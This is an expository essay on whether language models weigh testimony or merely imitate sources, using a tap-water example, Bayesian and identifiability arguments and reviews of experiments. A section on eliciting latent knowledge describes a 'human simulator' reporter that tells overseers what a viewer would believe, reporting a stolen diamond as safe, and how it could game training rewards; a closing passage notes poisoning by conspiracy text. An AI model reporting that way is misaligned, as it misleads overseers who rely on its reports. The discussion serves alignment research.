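# Why a language model's accuracy under a reliable source's name does not show that it models testimony

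## Assertions, facts and sources in what a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the program again. Developers train the model, which is a neural network, on an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. They adjust the network's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually come next in those documents become more probable. Chat assistants start out this way, and developers then train them further to be useful in conversation.

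Some authors in the training data are right more often than others. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes the usual mixture as factual text, such as Wikipedia, alongside casual text, such as social media posts. A model trained on that mixture may answer more accurately when its prompt suggests a careful author than when it suggests a careless one. This does not show that the model has learned whom to trust, because it may have learned only how each kind of author writes, and the two are hard to tell apart.

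### What next-token prediction rewards

Each token in the training text adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that the question "Does this town's tap water contain too much lead?" appears in a hundred documents, followed by "yes" in seventy and "no" in thirty, and that the water is in fact clean. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of about 0.61 on the answer (using natural logarithms). A model that gives the true answer, "no", a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of about 3.23. Training pushes towards the first model because a probability of 0.7 for "yes" minimizes the average penalty, which depends on how often each answer appears in the documents and not on whether the water is clean.

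In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this first stage of training, called pretraining, as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data. They note that the data inevitably contain errors and half-truths. They also prove that a well-fitted model should make some false statements even if every training document is true, because some facts follow no pattern that a network could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. So a model can give a false answer because of a gap in what it learned or because it learned a false text well.

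Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called the latter kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training text makes likely. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly out of superstition or misconception, and found that the largest models of the day were generally the least truthful on them. When they changed one to three words in a question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they usually do, so the form of the questions is unlikely to explain the result. Those models are long out of date, and Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite later work in which truthfulness rises again beyond a certain size. But next-token prediction still rewards models for giving the answer that people wrote, which is the incentive Lin and colleagues identified.

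The problem arises because the best prediction depends on the context. If most of the seventy false answers about the water come from one rumour site, a network lowers its penalty by giving "yes" a high probability after that site's header and a low probability after an encyclopedia's. Training therefore rewards a network for picking up signs of who is writing.

### One question, two sources

Suppose a reference work and a rumour site both state whether the tap water in each of the same thousand towns contains more lead than the law allows. The reference work is mediocre, and many of its entries are out of date.

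An *assertion* is what a source says about a question, whether or not it is true. For one of the towns, the reference work's entry reads "no" and the rumour site's post reads "yes", so there are two assertions. The *fact* is whether the lead is there, which depends on the pipes and would be the same if nobody had written about the town.

A source's *reliability* is the probability that its assertion matches the fact. Suppose this is 60% for the reference work and 30% for the rumour site, so that they get about 600 and 300 of the thousand towns right, respectively. A model's *source-conditioned accuracy* is how often it is right when its prompt names or implies a particular source. To measure it here, an experimenter would put the reference work's header above the question for each town, compare the model's answers with laboratory results, and then repeat this with the rumour site's header.

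Real training runs show effects of this kind. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes an experiment that put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the rest. Starting a prompt with an address could then steer the model. The address factquizmaster.com raised its score on commonsense questions by 6 percentage points. No such site exists, so the model cannot have learned that site's record, and the gain presumably came from what the name resembles. Further tests, some with scrambled addresses, indicated that the addresses mainly served to group documents by source. A model can use such groups without estimating which group is right about the world.

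### How much one assertion is worth

Someone who does treat assertions as evidence has a rule to follow. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the new odds that the water contains lead:

odds after the assertion = odds before × P("yes" if there is lead) / P("yes" if there is none)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the source would assert "yes" if "yes" is true, divided by the probability that it would assert "yes" if "yes" is false. If a source is right with probability *r* whichever answer is true, the ratio for a "yes" is *r*/(1 − *r*).

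For the reference work, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, so its "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.5. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) should move to about 27%. For the rumour site, the ratio is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, and the same reader should drop to about 10%, so the site's "yes" is evidence that the water is clean. A source that is usually wrong on a yes/no question is informative, like one that is usually right, because its assertions vary with the fact. A source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1 and can be ignored.

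A single reliability figure can mislead. If 30% of the towns have lead in their water and the rumour site posts "yes" about every town, it is right 30% of the time, as before. But it would post "yes" whether or not a town had lead, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the post carries no information. The ratio of 3/7 holds only if the source is wrong equally often when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no".

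*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models from the Qwen and Gemma families follow Bayes' rule when a prompt states a source's reliability. Each question had four options. The prompt suggested an answer and declared the accuracy of the predictor behind it, at nine levels from 0% to 100%. If the predictor's errors spread evenly over the other three options, a suggestion from a predictor with accuracy *r* has a likelihood ratio of 3*r*/(1 − *r*). The suggestion should therefore make the suggested answer less likely when the declared accuracy is below 25%, the level of chance. In both models, it made that answer more likely on average, even at a declared accuracy of 0%. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the logarithm of the odds by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

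Both models moved away from an answer when a professor was said to have ruled it out, so they could use a negative hint. But they failed to infer that an answer from a bad enough source is also a negative hint. Guo and colleagues tested models of around two billion parameters and leave open how far larger ones behave the same way. Source cues still affect recent models. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models object less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

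These results don't establish what pretraining teaches, because the models had also gone through later training. Guo and colleagues show that later training can change how a network treats sources. They first trained a small network to respond correctly to two artificial sources, one informative and one worthless, so that a hint from the worthless source did not change the odds. When they then rewarded the network for following hints from either source, the worthless source's hints raised the odds substantially. A chat assistant that trusts a liar may therefore have started from a model that weighed sources well, so the failure in Qwen and Gemma is weaker evidence than it first appears that pretrained models don't weigh sources.

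### Where the question comes from

Philosophers have long asked when a person may believe something because someone else said it. One question in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* is whether the hearer needs grounds for thinking the speaker reliable. Reductionists hold that the warrant for believing testimony comes from perception, memory and induction, so people believe witnesses because witnesses have proved reliable before. Anti-reductionists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents the dispute, take testimony to be a source of warrant in itself. Formal epistemologists use statistical models in which a hearer who receives a report revises estimates of the claim and the source together. A network that learns from text alone fits neither account easily, since it has never checked a report against its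 own observations. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that such a model inherits the artifacts of testimony without the standing of a testifier. It also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the record of who said what. If so, training is most likely to lose the information about sources that is most needed to weigh testimony.

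The idea that language models work out who is writing owes much to Jacob Andreas. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), he argued that a good next-token predictor has to infer something about the author of the text so far, because the author's beliefs and goals affect what comes next. He illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the last third believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is an unlabeled list of ten propositions that its single author believes.

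Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while the other 36% were consistent only with an author who believes everything. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. It had therefore inferred the type of author and used it to generate text.

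Andreas writes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to hold, as a whole, a belief about any given proposition. In his view, beliefs exist only for the individual authors that the model imitates in context.

In his toy example, the process that generates the articles contains authors and propositions, but it never specifies whether A or B is true. The network learned to identify authors and write like them from data that contained no facts to weigh. Skill at identifying and imitating authors is therefore not, by itself, evidence of skill at weighing facts.

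### From accuracy to weighing

The argument under examination goes like this: the model is accurate when the source is reliable, so it must be weighing testimony.

Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, and Andreas reports that the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained anything about the test questions, so Andreas takes the change as evidence that the model could distinguish true answers from false ones and would favour the true ones when the supposed author meant to inform.

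However, the 58% includes answers like "No comment", which Lin and colleagues counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Only 21% of the answers under the professor prompt were both true and informative, and they found that changing the prompt had no significant effect on that share. Much of the improvement under the professor's name therefore seems to have come from more cautious answers. A careful author declines to answer more often than a crank does, and a model can copy that habit too.

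Even if the gain had been real knowledge, the inference would still fail. Suppose a model has memorised every answer about lead in the reference work and on the rumour site, and holds nothing else. It is right about 600 towns in a thousand under the reference work's header and about 300 under the rumour site's. Its source-conditioned accuracy equals each source's reliability because it repeats the source, without ever using an assertion as evidence about the water.

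Towns that neither source covers would make a better test, because the network would have no answers to repeat, but it could still imitate the sources. For example, the rumour site's authors might post "yes" about any town that once had a factory, and the reference work's editors might write "no" unless a regulator has complained. A network that learned these habits would apply them to new towns and be right about as often as each source would have been. A predictor that only imitates sources, one that tracks consensus and one that weighs evidence can all produce these scores.

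A model that imitates reliable authors differs from one that weighs evidence on questions where those authors are silent or wrong. The imitator has no true answer to copy, while the model that weighs evidence might still reach one. Joshi and colleagues, who explain truthfulness as imitation of truthful groups of authors, expect it not to generalise to contexts where the training text holds no true statement. These are also the questions on which people would most like help. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, which separates "someone claimed x" from x itself. Such proposals depend on getting a model that weighs evidence.

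## Three ways to predict what a source will say

A model that repeats sources, one that tracks consensus and one that weighs evidence each treat an assertion as depending on different things. Writing each one as a formula lets us work out where their predictions agree. The formulas describe patterns of prediction, not how a neural network computes, and a network could have learned any of them or some mixture.

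Suppose three sources answer the same question *q*, whether a certain town's tap water contains too much lead. Their assertions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, are each "yes" or "no". A text predictor has to assign a probability to every combination of the three.

### The direct imitator

A *direct imitator* learns what each source says about each question, and nothing that connects the sources. It uses only P(assertion | source, question), so its probability for the three assertions together is a plain product:

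P(a₁, a₂, a₃ | q) = P(a₁ | source 1, q) × P(a₂ | source 2, q) × P(a₃ | source 3, q)

The product implies that, for a given question, one source's assertion carries no information about another's. With three sources and a thousand towns, this imitator needs 3,000 separate probabilities, and learning one does not help estimate the others.

An imitator can be less literal than this. Besides picking up each author's habits, it can use the resemblance between authors. In the account that Joshi and colleagues give of how text arises, a *persona*, meaning a cluster of authors with shared features, determines what its authors are like, and each author then writes text. A model that learned this structure could guess what an author would say about a new question by averaging over personas:

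P(assertion | source, q) = sum over personas of P(persona | source) × P(assertion | persona, q)

This fills many gaps in the imitator's knowledge, but it does so by copying similar authors. Nothing in the formula stands for the lead.

### The consensus model

A *consensus model* adds one variable *c* for each question, which all the sources share. The variable takes the value "yes" or "no", and each source has its own tendency to go along with it. Since nobody observes *c*, the model adds up the two possibilities:

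P(a₁, a₂, a₃) = P(c = yes) × P(a₁ | c = yes) × P(a₂ | c = yes) × P(a₃ | c = yes) + the same product with c = no

A model can use this formula to predict one source's answer from the answers of others. If two sources answer "yes", then *c* is probably "yes", and the third source will probably answer "yes" too. But *c* stands only for what the sources tend to agree on. If most websites repeat a superstition, *c* takes the superstition's value, and the model predicts the next website well.

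### The testimony model

A *testimony model* has a *fact variable* *f* for each question, which stands for what is so. What a source asserts depends on the fact and on the source's reliability *r*. (A source that errs more often in one direction needs two numbers, one for when the truth is "yes" and one for when it is "no".) The fact also has consequences beyond what anyone says. Lead in the water changes the result of a laboratory test, for example. Such a result is an *anchor*: evidence about a fact that is not itself an assertion, like a measurement, a proof or the output of a program. With an anchor *e*, the formula is:

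P(a₁, a₂, a₃, e) = P(f = yes) × P(a₁ | f = yes, r₁) × P(a₂ | f = yes, r₂) × P(a₃ | f = yes, r₃) × P(e | f = yes) + the same product with f = no

Without the anchor, this formula has the same form as the consensus model's, with a source's reliability in place of its tendency to go along with the others, and *f* in place of *c*. So the two models can give the same probability to every combination of assertions, and only the link to evidence of another kind makes *f* a fact variable.

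Calling a variable "the truth" does not create that link. Bengio and colleagues want their system to have the structure of a testimony model, and they require that whenever an author claims *x*, the variable "*x* is true" be among the possible explanations of the claim. They add that the wider pattern of evidence, and not the wording alone, must determine what such a variable means.

### Where the models agree and where they part

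Suppose source A is a survey by water engineers that is right 95% of the time and contains an answer to the question about this town. All three models have learned the survey's text. When a prompt includes A's name, all three give the survey's recorded answer, because that is the correct prediction of the survey's text. Across many towns, all three are right 95% of the time.

The testimony model gives A's answer even when its own estimate of the fact differs. Suppose the survey answered "no" for this town, while eight independent local newspapers, each right 60% of the time, answered "yes". Starting from even odds, A's "no" multiplies the odds of lead by 1/19 and each newspaper's "yes" multiplies them by 1.5. The final odds are about 1.35, which is a 57% probability of lead. The model still writes "no" under A's name, so its accuracy there measures A's record and not the model's own estimate.

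Now suppose that A never covered the town, and that three of those newspapers answered "yes". For the testimony model, the odds of lead are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, which is a probability of 0.77. A would say "yes" if there is lead and A is right, or if there is none and A is wrong:

P(A says "yes") = 0.95 × 0.77 + 0.05 × 0.23 = 0.74

The direct imitator has no rule for this case. It never saw A's answer for the town. It could fall back on how often A says "yes" in general, which would be half the time if half the towns have lead, or on A's habits if it has learned any. Either way, the three newspapers would not change its prediction, because its formula does not connect them to A.

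A silent source therefore distinguishes the testimony model from the direct imitator, but not from the consensus model. If A agrees with the consensus 95% of the time and each newspaper does so 60% of the time, the consensus model also gives 0.74.

An anchor can distinguish those two models. Suppose a laboratory tests the water with a method that is right 99% of the time, and the result is "no". In the testimony model, the odds of lead drop from 3.375 to about 0.034, a probability of 0.03, and the probability that A would say "yes" drops to 0.08. The consensus model cannot use the measurement, so its probability that A would say "yes" stays at 0.74.

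A consensus model could treat a laboratory as one more source, since a language model meets laboratory results as text, like everything else. A result would then change the model's prediction, but by an amount that depends on how often laboratories agree with what people say. On topics where laboratories regularly contradict popular belief, a consensus model would learn to give their results little weight, or even to count them as evidence that the consensus is the opposite. A testimony model would give the results more weight than popular belief on those topics, if it had learned elsewhere that measurements track the facts.

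The testimony model's estimate of the fact is 0.77, but no source's name in the prompt makes it give "yes" that probability. It gives "yes" 0.74 under A's name and 0.55 under a newspaper's name, since the newspaper would often be wrong. The prediction equals the estimate of the fact only for a source that is never wrong, and the training text contains no such source.

### Learning reliability from agreement

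A testimony model needs an estimate of how reliable each source is. If laboratory results were available for many towns, it could calculate how often each source was right. Without those results, it can still largely determine each source's reliability from how often the sources agree with each other.

Suppose that half the towns have lead, that each source is equally often wrong in both directions, and that the sources make their mistakes independently. Take the share of towns on which two sources agree and subtract the share on which they disagree. The result equals (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. Three sources that are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time have factors of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. They therefore produce these differences:

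- sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of towns, a difference of 0.48
- sources 1 and 3 agree on 58% of towns, a difference of 0.16
- sources 2 and 3 agree on 56% of towns, a difference of 0.12

Someone who knows only the three differences can work backwards to two possible sets of accuracies. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.12 gives 0.64, which is the square of source 1's factor. The factor is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, so source 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The other two sources are right 80% and 60% of the time in the first case, and 20% and 40% in the second.

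Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, develop this idea into a method for three or more sources that also handles uneven base rates and lopsided errors. They trace the problem to Dawid and Skene (1979). They use the estimated error rates to weight each source's answer, then combine the answers. For sources with even errors, the weight is proportional to the logarithm of *r*/(1 − *r*), which again follows from Bayes' rule. An engineers' survey that is right 95% of the time gets a little more than seven times the weight of one of the newspapers.

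The method cannot determine each source's reliability when there are only two sources. Their single difference of 0.48 could come from reliabilities of 90% and 80%, 98% and 75%, or about 85% for both.

Statisticians call this a question of *identifiability*. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) describes it as the question of whether one could, in principle, recover the parameters from exact knowledge of how the observed variables are distributed. If not, more data cannot help.

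Counting parameters gives a first idea of the answer. For a yes/no fact and three sources with lopsided errors, the testimony model without anchors has seven parameters: how often the fact is "yes", and two error rates for each source. Three yes/no assertions can combine in eight ways, and the eight probabilities must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. With two sources, the model has five parameters but the data supply only three independent numbers, so infinitely many parameter settings fit equally well.

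Having at least as many independent numbers as parameters does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite an example of Goodman's, with three hidden classes and four yes/no variables, in which infinitely many parameter settings fit even though there are 14 parameters and 15 independent numbers. A theorem by Kruskal settles the case of three sources. For a yes/no fact, it guarantees a unique solution, up to renaming the two values, if both values occur and each source answers differently, on average, when the fact is "yes" than when it is "no". A rumour site that posts "yes" about every town fails the second condition, so it cannot serve as the third source.

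Stanghellini and Vantaggi (2010), in *Identification of discrete concentration graph models with one hidden binary variable*, state that when every source depends on the hidden variable, the model is identified up to that renaming if and only if there are at least three sources. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) likewise proves that two observed variables are too few, however many values the hidden variable has. Questions with more options do not generally need more sources. A condition that Allman and colleagues derive from Kruskal's theorem shows that three sources choosing among the same four answers are enough, apart from exceptional parameter values.

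All of this depends on the sources making their mistakes independently. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) gives advisers who did not communicate with each other as an approximate example. Stanghellini and Vantaggi show that some dependence does no harm, but if the sources form two blocks and every source in a block depends on all the others in it, the blocks count as only two sources, however many websites they contain.

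### Which answer is the true one

Two solutions remain, one with reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% and the other with 10%, 20% and 40%. Both produce exactly the same assertions, but the towns that the model sorts into the "lead" group have lead in one solution and are clean in the other. Because of this *label swapping*, a model can find that the towns fall into two groups and how strongly each source's answers vary with the group, but not which group has lead.

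In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues used artificial data with the same symmetry. They invented arithmetic operators, each with two possible interpretations, and randomly chose one interpretation of each operator to call true. Two of their four artificial authors used the "true" interpretation at least 80% of the time, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. Swapping the words "true" and "false" throughout would leave the set-up unchanged. A network trained on the equations could learn to tell the two pairs of authors apart, but nothing in the equations marked one pair as the truthful one.

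People who use these statistical methods settle the swap with an assumption. Jaffe and colleagues assume that most sources are better than chance, which selects the solution with 90%, 80% and 60%. This is reasonable for trained classifiers or paid annotators, but less safe for questions that many people answer from superstition. If the assumption is false, the method gets every answer backwards, with no sign of the error in the data.

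Logical relations between questions can also break the tie. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use the fact that when sources give answers that exclude each other, at least one source must be wrong. On four real data sets, this let them estimate accuracies to within a few percentage points without labels. Suppose that exactly one of three companies supplies a town's water, and sources are asked about each company in turn. The correct answers are one "yes" and two "no". The swapped solution would have two suppliers, so the constraint excludes it. But a mistaken consensus can also satisfy the constraint, because people who are wrong about which company supplies the town still agree that only one does.

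An anchor is more direct. If a laboratory tests one town perfectly and its result matches source 1's answer, the odds that source 1 is right 90% of the time rather than 10% increase by a factor of nine. Two matches increase them by a factor of 81. Because each source's reliability is the same for all towns, two measurements nearly settle the labels for every town. They don't help with vaccines unless the model has reason to think that reliability on water carries over. Even a base rate can identify the right solution if it isn't close to 50%. If pipe inspections show that a fifth of towns have lead, a solution in which four fifths have it must be the swapped one.

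Anchors also guard against a worse mistake than a swap. Suppose each town has a popular belief about its water, which is right in 70% of towns, and the three sources consult only this belief. They repeat it 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. The sources then agree with each other on 74%, 58% and 56% of towns, exactly as before, and a statistician using the method will again conclude that source 1 is right 90% of the time. But the hidden variable the method has found is the popular belief, and source 1 is right about the water 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

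More text from these sources would never reveal the error, because their assertions really are independent given the popular belief. Assuming that most sources beat chance would not reveal it either, since all of them do in this example. A hundred laboratory results would reveal it, because source 1 would match about 66 of them instead of 90. The statistics of assertions can identify whatever makes the sources agree, but that may or may not be the fact, so the consensus model is a serious rival to the testimony model.

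### Can a perfect predictor be a mere imitator?

A defender of language models has a good reply to all this. The direct imitator fails in the case of the silent survey because its formula leaves out every connection between sources. A real language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including what other sources have said. The rules of probability allow anyone to break up a joint distribution in that way:

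P(a₁, a₂, a₃) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂)

Suppose that text arises as the testimony model describes, and that a network has learned to predict the joint distribution of assertions perfectly. The network must then give the same probabilities as the testimony model, however it computes them. The survey and the three newspapers have 16 possible combinations of answers. The probability that all three newspapers say "yes" is 0.14, and the probability that all four sources do is 0.1042. Dividing 0.1042 by 0.14 gives 0.74, the probability that the survey says "yes" given that the newspapers do. A table of 16 probabilities therefore predicts the silent survey correctly without a fact variable or reliabilities. If anchors also appear in the text, a larger table can include them. One could argue that a good enough predictor does everything a testimony model does.

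The reply's mathematics is right, so no test confined to the distribution a network has fully learned can distinguish a testimony model from a sufficiently detailed table. The two can then be told apart only by how the network generalises or by its internal mechanism.

Generalisation matters because no network learns the full distribution. For twenty sources, a table needs 1,048,575 independent numbers for each kind of question, while the testimony model needs 41. Most combinations of twenty answers will never occur in training, so a table has no entry for them, but a testimony model can still compute a prediction from the same 41 numbers. If a network gives roughly the right probability for combinations absent from its training data, it has learned something more compact than a table. This could still be a consensus model, which needs just as few numbers, so a test also has to include an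 anchor or some other case in which the consensus is wrong.

A network that contains a fact variable should use it for every source that reports on the fact. If an experimenter switched the variable from "no" to "yes", the probability of a "yes" should rise from 0.05 to 0.95 under the survey's name and from 0.4 to 0.6 under a newspaper's. For a rumour site that is right 30% of the time, it should fall from 0.7 to 0.3. A table has no single place where one change would have all these effects. Switching a consensus variable would also have them, so the experimenter would still have to find out whether the variable responds to anchors.

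The reply also concerns only the probabilities of assertions, but someone who asks whether the water is safe wants the probability that it is. The joint distribution of assertions does not determine that probability. After the three newspapers say "yes", the swapped solution gives lead a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.77, although both solutions give 0.74 for the survey. Even a perfect predictor of text therefore needs an anchor or an assumption to get from its predictions to the probability that the water is safe.

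### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a closely related problem in AI alignment. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge from the video.

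Two different reporters would do well in that training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find. They give different answers when a thief leaves a convincing fake or tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could detect. The direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

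A language model that writes as source A resembles the human simulator because it predicts what A would say. On questions that A gets right, nobody can distinguish this from reporting the fact. The direct translator corresponds to reading off the testimony model's fact variable. In the vault example, however, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor has worked out what happened to the diamond, since it could not otherwise predict the footage. The dispute here is whether a network trained on text holds any such estimate of the facts.

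The comparison also shows that imitation can involve careful reasoning. The human simulator reasons from the video just as a careful viewer would. Similarly, a network that has to predict what an engineer would write about an unsurveyed town may reason from the age of the pipes, as the engineer does. It would then miss what the engineer misses, and we could identify it as an imitator only by using questions on which the engineer would reason to a false answer.

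The two reporters are hard to separate with better training data. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a person operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then label the result truthfully. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would fail on those cases. But a simulator of an ideally thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would pass but still miss tricks that depend on physics no human understands.

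Adjusting the training objective has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can get that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible.

These worst-case arguments show that a bad reporter could pass a given kind of training, but not how likely training is to produce one. Christiano and colleagues also say that labelling what happened by some means other than human judgement would give the direct translator an advantage, although they doubt that any such labels would suffice in the worst case. These labels are easy to get for tap water. A laboratory can test the water in towns where the survey, the newspapers and popular belief are all wrong, and an experimenter can keep the results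 out of the training text.

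## What experiments on source cues and author types have found

Researchers have trained networks on text by artificial authors, labelled statements with artificial sources, and changed the names attached to claims in a prompt. Few set out to compare a direct imitator, a consensus model and a testimony model, so we have to work out how each would have behaved. In most of the experiments, at least two of the three models would have behaved the same way.

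### Clusters of truthful authors

Joshi and colleagues proposed personas to explain why language models can often separate true statements from false ones, although nobody labels the training text as true or false. To test the idea, they asked Alpaca, a 2023 chat model, questions from TruthfulQA and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as input, to predict whether each answer would be truthful. Given the state after the question but before any of the answer, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms) of about 65%. A probe on the instruction, which was the same for every question, did no better than guessing.

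Since the model had not yet answered, the probe must have picked up something about the question. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it detected the question's style or a false presupposition. The probe's success is compatible with all three models. An imitator with personas would produce this result because a question written like a conspiracy forum post is usually followed by a conspiracy forum's answer. A consensus model gives false answers where popular belief is false, and a testimony model gives them where its evidence is poor. Either condition could show in the wording of a question.

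The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on a small set of examples. Training on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions raised its share of truthful answers to the other 164 from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10%. The questions have no facts in common, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help answer a question about weather and climate. A quarter of the examples worked as well as all of them, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise the score. The examples did not contain the answers Alpaca needed, so it had learned a way of answering.

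Part of this may have been a trick specific to the test, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition and "no" is often right. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so there is better evidence that the effect of false answers carried over than that the effect of true answers did.

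The improvement from 39% to 74% is evidence only against an imitator without personas, which would not have improved at all because nothing in it connects one question to another. An imitator with personas would have improved because the training examples would have selected the truthful persona. A testimony model could also have improved by switching from what people usually write to its own estimate of the fact. Even a consensus model could have improved by learning to write as an author who departs from popular belief.

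Joshi and colleagues had more control over their arithmetic data, in which they chose at random which of an operator's two interpretations counted as true. If the true interpretation is addition and the false one is subtraction, the true answer for 3 and 2 is 5 and the false answer is 1. They trained a small network from scratch on equations by seven artificial authors, A to G, with the author's name in front of each equation. Authors A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three. The researchers then tested what the network wrote under the names D to G for the fourth operator.

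In one version of the data, A and B nearly always used the true interpretations of the operators, and C nearly always used the false ones. The network gave true answers for the fourth operator under the name of G, who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers under the name of D, who had been untruthful. In another version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap, so the data had no cluster of truthful authors. The clear pattern disappeared, and the network tended to give false answers for the fourth operator under G's name because the author most similar to G had used that operator's false interpretation.

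G is like a survey that never covered a town. An imitator that only stores what each author wrote makes no prediction for G, so the result counts against it. But three other models also get G right. An imitator with personas can copy A and B, a consensus model can rely on G having agreed with them so far, and a testimony model without anchors can do the same under another name.

The experiment shows that a network can learn which authors belong to the same group and extend their habits to a new operator. It cannot show that the network favours one group because that group is right, since nothing in the equations marks one group as the truthful one.

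The version without a cluster is slightly more informative. A reader who knew the true interpretations would have given A, B and C no weight, because each was right about half the operators. The network instead copied the author most similar to G, as an imitator would. But it could not find out which interpretations were true, and its predictions varied a lot from run to run.

Joshi and colleagues also studied how the network chose between the two answers. They trained one probe to read the true answer from its internal state just before it wrote anything, and another to read the false answer. The first was right at least 91% of the time and the second at least 79%, whichever author's name preceded the equation. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation scored below 50%. The network seems to compute both answers and then pick the one that fits the author. Finding the true answer inside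 a network is therefore weak evidence that the network represents it as true. Any search for a "truth direction" in a network's internal state has to address this objection.

Joshi and colleagues write that their experiments show only that there are features a model can use to group truthful authors. Without knowing what those features are, or whether they are spurious, they find it hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what truthfulness is. They also made the true and false answers equally easy to compute. In real text the truth may be simpler, which could lead a network to favor it even when the text is contradictory and names no sources.

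### Learning which tag to rely on

A testimony model has to learn a source's reliability from how well the source's statements fit with other evidence. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which a network could do something like this. The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases. The training text contained definitions, such as a tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

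The two tags were random six-character strings. Definitions under the reliable tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the training text, while those under the unreliable tag never did. For example, if the unreliable tag defined an alias as Socrates, the answers to questions about that alias were false of Socrates. Each definition and each question was in a separate document, and the model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, had to connect them.

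In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the network on definitions of new aliases for new people. A third carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag and a third a tag it had never seen, but this time all the definitions were correct. The text included no questions about the new aliases, so only the first stage could have taught the network to treat the tags differently. When later asked about these aliases, the network answered better for those defined under the reliable tag than under the unreliable one. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, and it was larger for direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" The researchers call this effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how much the network learned from later text.

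A direct imitator would have learned the new definitions under every tag and repeated them on request, but would not have used them to answer separate questions. A consensus model and a testimony model would both have produced the observed difference. The tags had no meaning before training, so the network must have learned their value from how well the definitions agreed with other documents. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the definitions under each tag consistent half the time, the network stopped distinguishing between the tags, in line with Bayes' rule. Of the older experiments, this one best supports the testimony reading.

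However, the other documents were also just text. The reliable tag agreed with the answers in them, and the network would have learned the same thing if those answers had repeated a popular error. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could poison a model by giving a bad source support that seems consistent. This would happen to both a consensus model and a testimony model without anchors.

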